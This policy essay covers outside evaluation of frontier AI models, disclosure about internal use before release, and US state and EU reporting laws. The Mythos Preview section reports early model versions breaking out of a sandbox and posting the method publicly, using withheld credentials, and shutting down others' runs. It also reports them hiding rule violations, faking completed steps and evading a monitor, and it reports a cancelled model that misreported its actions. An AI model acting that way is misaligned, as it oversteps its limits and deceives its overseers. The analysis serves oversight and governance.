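If an evaluator finds a hole in a company's security, the company should have time to close it before the finding is published and attackers read about it. That reason for delay doesn't apply to a finding that a released model deceives its users. Customers could act on that finding immediately, and a delay would mostly benefit the company.

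Even quarterly public reports usually come too late to affect a decision. An evaluator who discovers a problem in the first week might not publish it for three months, so she needs a quick way to reach someone with the power to stop a release. Charnock and colleagues want a senior safety employee to be accountable for the company's response, and they want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or a similar body. Transluce already has part of this arrangement. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns about its access or redactions directly to the committee.

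This is especially important because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The public will read about models OpenAI has already released, while the committee can also learn about at least one unreleased model. If the committee gets the findings on that model before OpenAI makes a decision about it, the assessment will be a good example of disclosure at decision time, though not to the public.

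### Familiarity, money and future jobs

Evaluators who spend months in an office may grow reluctant to criticise the people around them. Chiodo imagines them getting a badge and a desk, going to staff drinks on Fridays and making friends, and Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Banks and nuclear plants have the same problem with resident inspectors. One answer is to rotate the evaluators, but someone who has just learned how a company's systems work is much more useful than a newcomer, and few people are qualified to rotate in. Charnock et al. offer an easier alternative, in which the embedded team's colleagues outside the company periodically review the team's findings. An organisation with six people at Anthropic could probably start doing this at once.

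Payment is a more visible problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. On a plain reading, this arrangement fails the researchers' condition that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team that depends on this contract might not survive the loss.

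METR and Transluce don't take payment from the companies for this kind of work. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR itself has disclosed a subtler incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies", because it gets access to unreleased models and can use AI products without paying for all the computing power.

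Evaluators may also hope to work for the company, and a cooling-off period reduces the temptation to please a future employer. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The rule can also ease a company's fear that evaluators will take its secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under a strict rule might be a smaller risk than the company's own staff, who may be free to join a competitor directly. However, good people may refuse the job because of the rule. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures.

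Declaring conflicts takes little effort and lets the field keep using experienced people, many of whom have worked at or with AI companies. It is probably the most practical of these safeguards for now, but it leaves the conflict in place. None of the safeguards does much about the evaluator's need to be invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A long contract that the company can't easily end would also help, because an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing access the next month.

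### Who chooses the timing

The companies' established position is that developers should decide when evaluators come in and how much they examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that its members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, its intended use, the risks and the assessors' qualifications. A developer knows when a new safeguard is ready to test and which results are close to a danger threshold, and a badly timed assessment would waste scarce experts' time. The forum also says reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the company can still improve the tests.

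A developer also knows when an assessment is likely to be embarrassing, and Charnock and colleagues worry that companies will be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect good news. A company can agree to a fixed schedule instead, but that gives it time to tidy up before each visit. It can agree to an assessment after any serious incident or large jump in capability, but outsiders often can't see that one has occurred. Unannounced visits leave no time to tidy up, but security checks and access arrangements make them hard to organise at an AI company.

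Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer evaluators who are there all the time. American nuclear regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and bank regulators are continuously present at the largest banks. Amodei promised "ongoing access" along these lines. At OpenAI, the Apollo pilot lasts four months and the Transluce pilot six weeks, and each covers only the models and material that OpenAI has agreed to. If OpenAI trains a worrying model the week after the evaluators leave, OpenAI will again decide whether to call them back.

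## Models used inside a company before release

Most outsiders first read about a model in its system card, which the company usually publishes at release. By then its staff may have been using the model for weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a well-documented example, mainly because Anthropic was candid about what went wrong.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

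Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model looked so capable during training that the company first gave a small group 24 hours to check whether it might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests staff had made to coding agents, looked for signs that the model was deliberately failing tests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. The model refused, and they found no evidence of coherent bad goals. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a covert side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it claimed to have completed. Research leaders reviewed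 the findings and approved wider use.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 24 February | Anthropic completes the 24-hour review |
| 24 February | Staff get the first early version |
| Date not established | Some outside pilot users get early versions |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card |
| 8 April | Anthropic corrects several errors in the card |

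The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also found login credentials Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, and one shut down other people's test runs despite a warning to be careful. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, they broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

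Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It thinks these versions were taking reckless shortcuts on their assigned tasks and had no hidden goals. It also admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use them. The 24-hour review had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, where the worst behaviour later occurred.

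Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The system card, which runs to more than 240 pages, came out on the day of the announcement. That was on time by the usual measure, but six weeks after Anthropic decided to let staff use the model. Anthropic's February risk report didn't cover the model, since the most capable one it discussed was Opus 4.6. Under the current policy, each risk report covers especially dangerous internal models as of a date up to 30 days before the report.

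The card includes results from external testers, including government organisations, so some outsiders must have had access to Mythos Preview before April. If one of them had also read the review's recommendation on 24 February, she would have had the same reassuring evidence as Anthropic's research leaders and might well have agreed with them. She could have asked why nobody had tested longer sessions, but reports on the incidents of the next few weeks would probably have been more useful to her. A company learns a lot about a model from using it, so a single document at the start of internal use isn't enough.

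It is hard to say how typical six weeks is. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate that GPT-4 was used internally for roughly six months. For GPT-5, they know only that METR had access for three weeks before the release. They expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since competitors would benefit too, and this could lengthen the period of internal use before release.

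Some models are never released. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. A rule that requires system cards only for released models wouldn't cover this one. The head of OpenAI's safety systems explained the problems in a newspaper interview.

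### What companies could report, and when

Two proposals from 2026 try to separate reporting on internal models from product launches. Delaney and colleagues wrote one, published in April, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. The other, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), suggests questions in four areas and discusses why companies might not want to answer them.

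| Area | Examples of what to report | Why a company might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, for example at hacking | Rivals could learn about its strategy or an unannounced model |
| Uses | The tasks, and how long models work without human direction | It could reveal company methods or attract criticism |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors models, and whether it has tried to fool the monitors | Attackers could look for weaknesses |
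| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company forbids | It could expose poor internal procedures |

They also pick out four questions for companies that won't answer everything. Three are about the differences in capability, the safeguards, and the behaviour that a company watches for and how it would respond. The fourth is what share of changes to the system for training new models a human expert reviews, and how. This may be the most revealing, because a company can't answer it with a general statement about taking safety seriously.

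Delaney and colleagues want companies to make a safety case for internal use. It should cover both the danger that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the danger that an employee misuses or steals one. For each danger, the company should discuss means, motive and opportunity. For the model, these correspond closely to the inability, alignment and control arguments in other safety cases. The researchers expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run.

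Mythos Preview shows why a company should discuss all three. Anthropic found it better aligned than Opus 4.6, so a report on motive alone would have made it look like the safer model, but its greater abilities made its rare mistakes more serious.

Companies could put this information in system cards, which would save them from creating another kind of document. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate periodic reports because a system card could easily leave out internal work unrelated to building the released model. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

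Delaney and colleagues propose a more detailed rule. A model needs attention if it is riskier than anything the company has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes bad goals harder to rule out. If the model undermines the previous safety case, the company should update the regulator within 14 days. The company should also report every three months, in case many small changes add up to a large one.

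If this rule's 14 days ran from first internal use, a regulator would have received a safety case for Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. By then, staff could already have been using the model for two weeks. A company that has just completed an internal review should be able to share the conclusions the same day and send the full report later.

Both groups of researchers want a high-level public summary and a fuller confidential report. Delaney and colleagues would let companies redact the summary to protect intellectual property or public safety. Information about how a company guards against its own employees would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use it. They also want companies to give reasons for leaving out any expected evidence, and to include the strongest arguments against their conclusions.

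### What the law requires

Delaney and colleagues compare three sets of rules, and Charnock and colleagues add some details about who receives the reports.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | California's Office of Emergency Services | State regulator | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" | Same wording | In the report on each model |
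| What it covers | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Substantially the same | How the company uses the model, including to build or test other models; its security; why the risk is acceptable |
| Main gaps | Few requirements for the contents; no minimum standard for managing the risk | Same | Covers only companies that sign it; the underlying AI Act doesn't clearly cover internal use |

The state laws also require a company to publish its general approach to these risks, including how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The laws therefore treat internal use as a separate decision, but they don't require the regular reports to arrive before it is made. If a company had filed a quarterly report on 23 February, its next one would have been due in late May, and Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement would both have fallen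 between the two.

Deadlines are shorter for serious incidents, but they apply only after something has gone wrong. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU code gives them between two and 15 days.

Companies also have room to interpret the rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. California's law gives that only as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. Another such risk is that an employee uses an unreleased model to help make a weapon, which OpenAI's wording doesn't obviously cover. OpenAI may cover this in other policies, but a regulator would have good reason to ask whether it does.

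### Safety cases before training

A model can also cause harm before staff start using it for ordinary work, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company ran smaller experiments and looked for "more evidence of alignment".

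OpenAI announced this on 18 August and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept the run on hold until 28 August. The public therefore knew about a major training decision for ten days while it was still open. This is unusually early notice, but when the stated condition is "more evidence", outsiders would struggle to contribute much without knowing what evidence OpenAI already had and how much more it wanted.

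On 29 September OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that several senior managers would review the case and that each could veto the run. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incidents, and this would count in their performance reviews.

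These are only guidelines, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" that AI companies can't yet make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. A company could follow them fully and still give its staff a finished model without making a new safety case.

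The proposal doesn't appear to give outsiders a say before training. All the reviewers in IT之家's account work for the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists public disclosure last among OpenAI's recommendations, after the steps for investigating incidents. Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. An outside reviewer might not need a veto if she could send her comments to everyone who had one, since she would only have to persuade one of them.

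In November, OpenAI said it had started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. This fills much of the gap in the September guidelines. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the extra scrutiny is still internal.

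Outside evaluators will see some of the evidence. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as "complementing our safety cases", and Apollo's assignment fits that description because a safety case for internal use could rest on the claims it will examine. Mowshowitz reports that these claims are that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that demanding tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo plans two public reports, but the arrangement doesn't require OpenAI to wait for them before it starts another run.

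OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a rule for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. They do not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

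The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has published results for its models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. This is a serious weakness because a regulator that relies on the company's own measurements may not know when to demand a safety case.

### Rivals, attackers and confidential reports

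The main objection to all these proposals is that early disclosure could help the wrong people. Rivals might learn of a powerful new model months before the company is ready to sell it. Charnock and colleagues also worry that news of a company devoting more computing power to its own AI research could push others to do the same. Attackers would benefit most from details of the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving AI system might also read the reports.

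These concerns are reasonable, but they apply to some information much more than others. If Anthropic had announced in February that its new model could break into major operating systems, thieves might have been encouraged to try to steal the model before Anthropic's partners could use it to fix those systems. Attackers would have learned very little from a statement that staff had started using a substantially more capable model after a 24-hour review. Rivals would have learned something, but most presumably assume that Anthropic is always working on a better model.

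Confidential reporting answers most of the remaining objection. A regulator can read about an unreleased product without telling the company's competitors, and Charnock and colleagues suggest using the secure channels that auditors already use for sensitive documents. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to examine its own practices closely, since it won't have to publish every embarrassing result. It protects less well against attackers, because a government office holding detailed accounts of several companies' defences would be an attractive target. Evaluators could instead read the most sensitive parts at the company.

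Even with better security, a company could understate its risks in a confidential report, and a regulator without access to the models might not notice. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because their statements leave a written record. That may be too optimistic, since the record helps only if the truth comes out later, and little tends to come out about models that only employees can use. The researchers recommend more outside access like METR had for its *Frontier Risk Report*, when four companies let it examine their most capable internal models.

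Confidentiality also does not justify telling the public nothing. In August, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, without explaining how anyone could exploit it. A company could publish a similar notice on the day its staff start using a much more capable model, stating the date, the kind of work the model will do and which regulator or evaluator has the full report.

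## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires large companies to publish a frontier model's safety results by the time they release the model in California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Companies can still give their staff a new model without telling the public. Because these laws set the publication deadline at release, the public also has no right to see a model's safety results while the company is deciding whether to release it.

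Law firms describe the three states' laws differently. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The duties to publish at release are nearly identical, but the fines and audits differ.

### What California requires at release

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

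Both must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a label. It gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise:

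- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework, and their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow the framework for this model

A company can put all this in a system card, but system cards usually cover more than the law requires because "catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. For example, a company could leave out its tests for bad medical advice and still comply.

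Some of the excuses from 2025 would be harder to use under SB 53. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, but under this law a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, with no exception for previews or small groups of customers. The law does make an exception for third parties whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Companies can therefore arrange outside testing before they publish, though a company could abuse the exception by describing its first customers as testers.

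OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 was that it wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 instead defines frontier models by a fixed threshold of computing power. This is clearer in principle, but companies often keep secret how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not know whether the law covers a particular model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

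The vaguest term is "substantially modified", which SB 53 doesn't define. Each large developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough for a new report. This matters for models like GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no card of its own. If the Pro version is the same model with more computing power for each answer, OpenAI can reasonably argue that it hasn't modified the model. The 10^26 threshold doesn't settle the question either, since it counts only the computing used in training.

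A large developer must also publish and follow its framework. This makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to word them cautiously. A company could be fined for skipping outside testing that it promised before every release, but probably not if it said only that it "may consider" such testing. Stelling and colleagues had already found many such phrases in 2025. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

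### What the company can remove

SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as possible without revealing the secret. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

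Readers can now expect to learn, for example, that the company removed a description of a safeguard because attackers could use it, which is more than OpenAI told readers about its omissions for GPT-4. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to send the full text to the state, or require anyone outside the company to compare it with the published version.

Large developers can also easily avoid the rule, because they only have to publish summaries, and leaving something out of a summary doesn't count as a redaction. The main protection against a misleading summary is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

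### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 on the deadline for transparency reports, their required contents, the grounds for redaction and the five-year retention period. A company that has written a compliant report for California can use it in New York.

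The two states' framework requirements differ slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" matters such as testing and security, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This gives New York's officials a better basis for objecting to a vague framework.

New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office that identifies their owners, addresses and contacts, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. More importantly, the office can write rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring developers to provide information after serious incidents and to send their frameworks to the office. The wording may be broad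 enough to allow a rule that companies send the office a transparency report some days before release, which would change who sees the report and when.

The table compares the main documents but omits the confidential summaries on internal use. The Illinois fines come from the Senate-passed version of the bill, an earlier text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Document | Deadline | Recipient | Public version | Maximum penalty for a large developer |
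|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, California | At or before deployment | The public | The report, with redactions and reasons | $1 million per violation |
| Transparency report, New York | At or before deployment | The public | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Transparency report, Illinois | At or before deployment | The public | Same, with machine-readable summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
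| Changed framework, all three states | 30 days after a material change | The public | The framework and a justification, with redactions | As above for each state |
| Audit report, Illinois | 30 days after the company receives it | The public, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General | A summary and the redacted report | As above for Illinois |
| Ownership and contact statement, New York | Before operating in the state, then every two years | The new office | A list of companies that have filed | $1,000 a day |

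A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and the best-known developers earn far more. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, at least for companies that sell to cautious customers. Under the penalty sections, fines for a missing report apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must publish but apparently face no fine if they don't.

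### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Levi and colleagues say it is the first state law to require an independent outside audit of large frontier developers. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

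The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have enough power to do the job. The auditor describes the methods and information behind these findings, names the people who did the work, and discloses their conflicts of interest.

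The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own rules, so a company with a weak framework could pass. However, the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company has told the public that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor who takes this ban seriously would have to check whether the tests support that claim. Much of METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports has involved this kind of checking. The first few audits will show whether auditors interpret their task this broadly or only confirm that the required headings are covered.

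Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the act. The company can make them read this material on its premises, restrict notes and copying, and require confidentiality. Since the rules on redaction are in the audited section, the auditor should also check whether the company's redactions were necessary, a check that California's law does not include.

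The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the full audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If these officials ask for access to the report, the company can still give them a redacted version. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the officials' possession from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to receive some. But the act doesn't give them a clear right to one. This seems to be a mistake, since an official who suspects that the company has hidden a bad finding is the person who most needs the full text.

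The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

SB 315 also bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The act's list of defined terms doesn't include "financial interest", so an auditor that also promotes the company's products to its own clients, as Accenture does for Anthropic, might argue that it qualifies as independent. The company also chooses its auditor and could look for a more lenient one the following year.

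### California's rules for auditors

An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including access to experts in frontier model safety, but the act doesn't name anyone to decide whether a firm meets this standard. California has started to work on that problem, although it doesn't yet have an audit requirement like Illinois's.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about outside assessors of AI systems. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explains that the state will set up a system to qualify and designate "independent verification organizations", which can assess models, their risks and their safeguards. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and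 integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for assessing those risks. McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was acting because Washington was unable or unwilling to.

SB 53 itself only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so a company could presumably write that it rarely uses them. The new laws could still help companies that want a credible assessor and customers who want to know whether an assessor is competent. They could also help Illinois, because if California designates competent organisations before 2028, a company that hires an unlisted firm for its Illinois audit will face questions about that choice.

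### One model under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above the threshold. It releases the model on Monday 6 March 2028 and a substantially modified version on Monday 8 May.

In California the company must publish its transparency report by 6 March. If it removes a passage explaining how testers got past its safeguards, the report must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, and the company must keep the passage until March 2033. If the company had given the model to a bank on 28 February for the bank's own work, that would have counted as deployment and made the deadline earlier. Giving it to the bank mainly for testing would not have changed the deadline.

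The modified version needs a new or updated report by 8 May. If the company has given the model extra training in finding software flaws, for example, the public should get a summary of any new assessment of catastrophic risk on the day the modified version comes out. But the company applies its own written test for whether a modification is substantial. If it decided the extra training was minor, it would publish nothing, and outsiders might not know there was anything to question.

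New York sets the same two deadlines, which the same two reports should satisfy. The company must also have a current ownership statement on file with the New York office. If it published neither report, it could face fines of up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York.

Illinois imposes the same duties at release, but also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The act sets a 2028 start date for the framework and audit duties, but none for the transparency report. Because a large developer's report summarises assessments under its framework, the full reporting duty would most sensibly begin in 2028 too. By March of that year, the missing start date will no longer matter.

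The act requires the company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the company receives the audit report on 1 December, it has until 31 December to publish it. If it publishes on that last day, the findings would become public 300 days after the first release and 237 days after the second, and the company may have replaced both versions by then.

### The first year of SB 53

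Only California's law was in force during 2026, so any enforcement to date would have been there. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines. To show that a company misled the public, the Attorney General would probably need the unredacted documents, which is a good reason to make companies keep them. Keeping them for five years may not be enough if a model causes harm late in its life, and Illinois's longer period for audit reports would suit system cards better.

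The Attorney General may also hear from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This could alert the board to a bad safety test, though a quarterly update may arrive after the release that worried the employee.

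Starting in January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly summary of serious incidents and the Attorney General to produce one of employees' reports. Both summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, and neither has to count late or missing transparency reports. Anyone checking how well companies meet the release deadline will still have to compare the dates on the companies' websites.

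*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most detailed outside study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they claim. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws.

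In their November report, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They say hypothetical risks have become documented ones in the year since the law passed, for example when models gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In their view, California now needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be, will affect how California manages these risks for years.

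The first recommendation seems especially important because SB 53 provides for trust much better than for verification. It gives no agency explicit power to test a model before release or to demand the full version of a transparency report. SB 813 could supply qualified people to do the checking, but they would still need access.

The report discloses that some of its writers have a stake in the subject. One member of its writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties aren't a reason to dismiss the report, but they show how few people know this field well, which will also be a problem for anyone hiring an independent auditor.

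### Whether a yearly audit comes too late

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more demanding kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), six months before Illinois passed its law. Auditors would use extensive access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

They argue that publication alone can't give outsiders good reason to trust a company. Some important details are legitimately confidential, and others mean little to readers without expert knowledge. Public documents also rarely include enough detail to show the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether the company has softened or withheld bad results. A rule like SB 53's can make a company publish on time, but solving these problems requires someone to look at what the company didn't publish.

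Audits can be more or less thorough, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much a given audit can establish:

- **AAL-1** is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and relies heavily on information from the company. It corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
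- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Illinois's audit is hard to place on this scale. Its access to unredacted documents and its attention to internal controls resemble AAL-2, but an auditor who interpreted the job narrowly could check compliance without testing any models. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover more kinds of harm, including addiction to AI and theft of user data. They propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

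The biggest objection to a yearly audit is that it can't inform a release decision. In the example above, the company made two such decisions months before the auditor reported. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the company changes its models or software. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track faster changes.

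This would cost much more than a yearly visit, and there may not be enough qualified auditors to do it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some professional interest in more auditing. Their argument about timing is still persuasive, because a company that releases several models a year will make most of its decisions between yearly audits.

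A late audit can still establish things that a system card can't. Illinois requires each framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, so an auditor could check the records to see whether that review took place, whether the tests were complete by then, and what the executives had read. Outsiders never got clear answers to these questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies that expect an audit every year also have a good reason to finish the paperwork before launch.

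A company could also ask its auditor to read the draft system card a few weeks before a release. This could be fairly quick, because the auditor would already know the company's systems and have permission to see confidential material. But it would create a new conflict of interest, since the auditor would later have to audit a release it had advised on. The company could avoid this by using a second firm for the early review, if it could find one.

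## Confidential reports to governments in the European Union and the United States

California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish a summary of a model's safety results, but those governments don't automatically get the full text. In the European Union, by contrast, companies that follow the EU's code of practice give a regulator the full report by the time they release a model, and only sometimes have to publish a summary. The United States government has also started reviewing some models before release, but it has published very little about how it decides.

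### What the European regulator receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that these developers can use to show they comply. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* from July 2025.

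Companies that sign the chapter must send a "model report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It combines much of what would otherwise go into a system card and a safety case:

- what the model can do, how the company trained it, and how people use it, including inside the company
- why the risks are acceptable, with what margin for error, and what would make this justification fail
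- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all relevant test results, how the company ran the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- the safeguards and security measures, and the known limits of the safeguards
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

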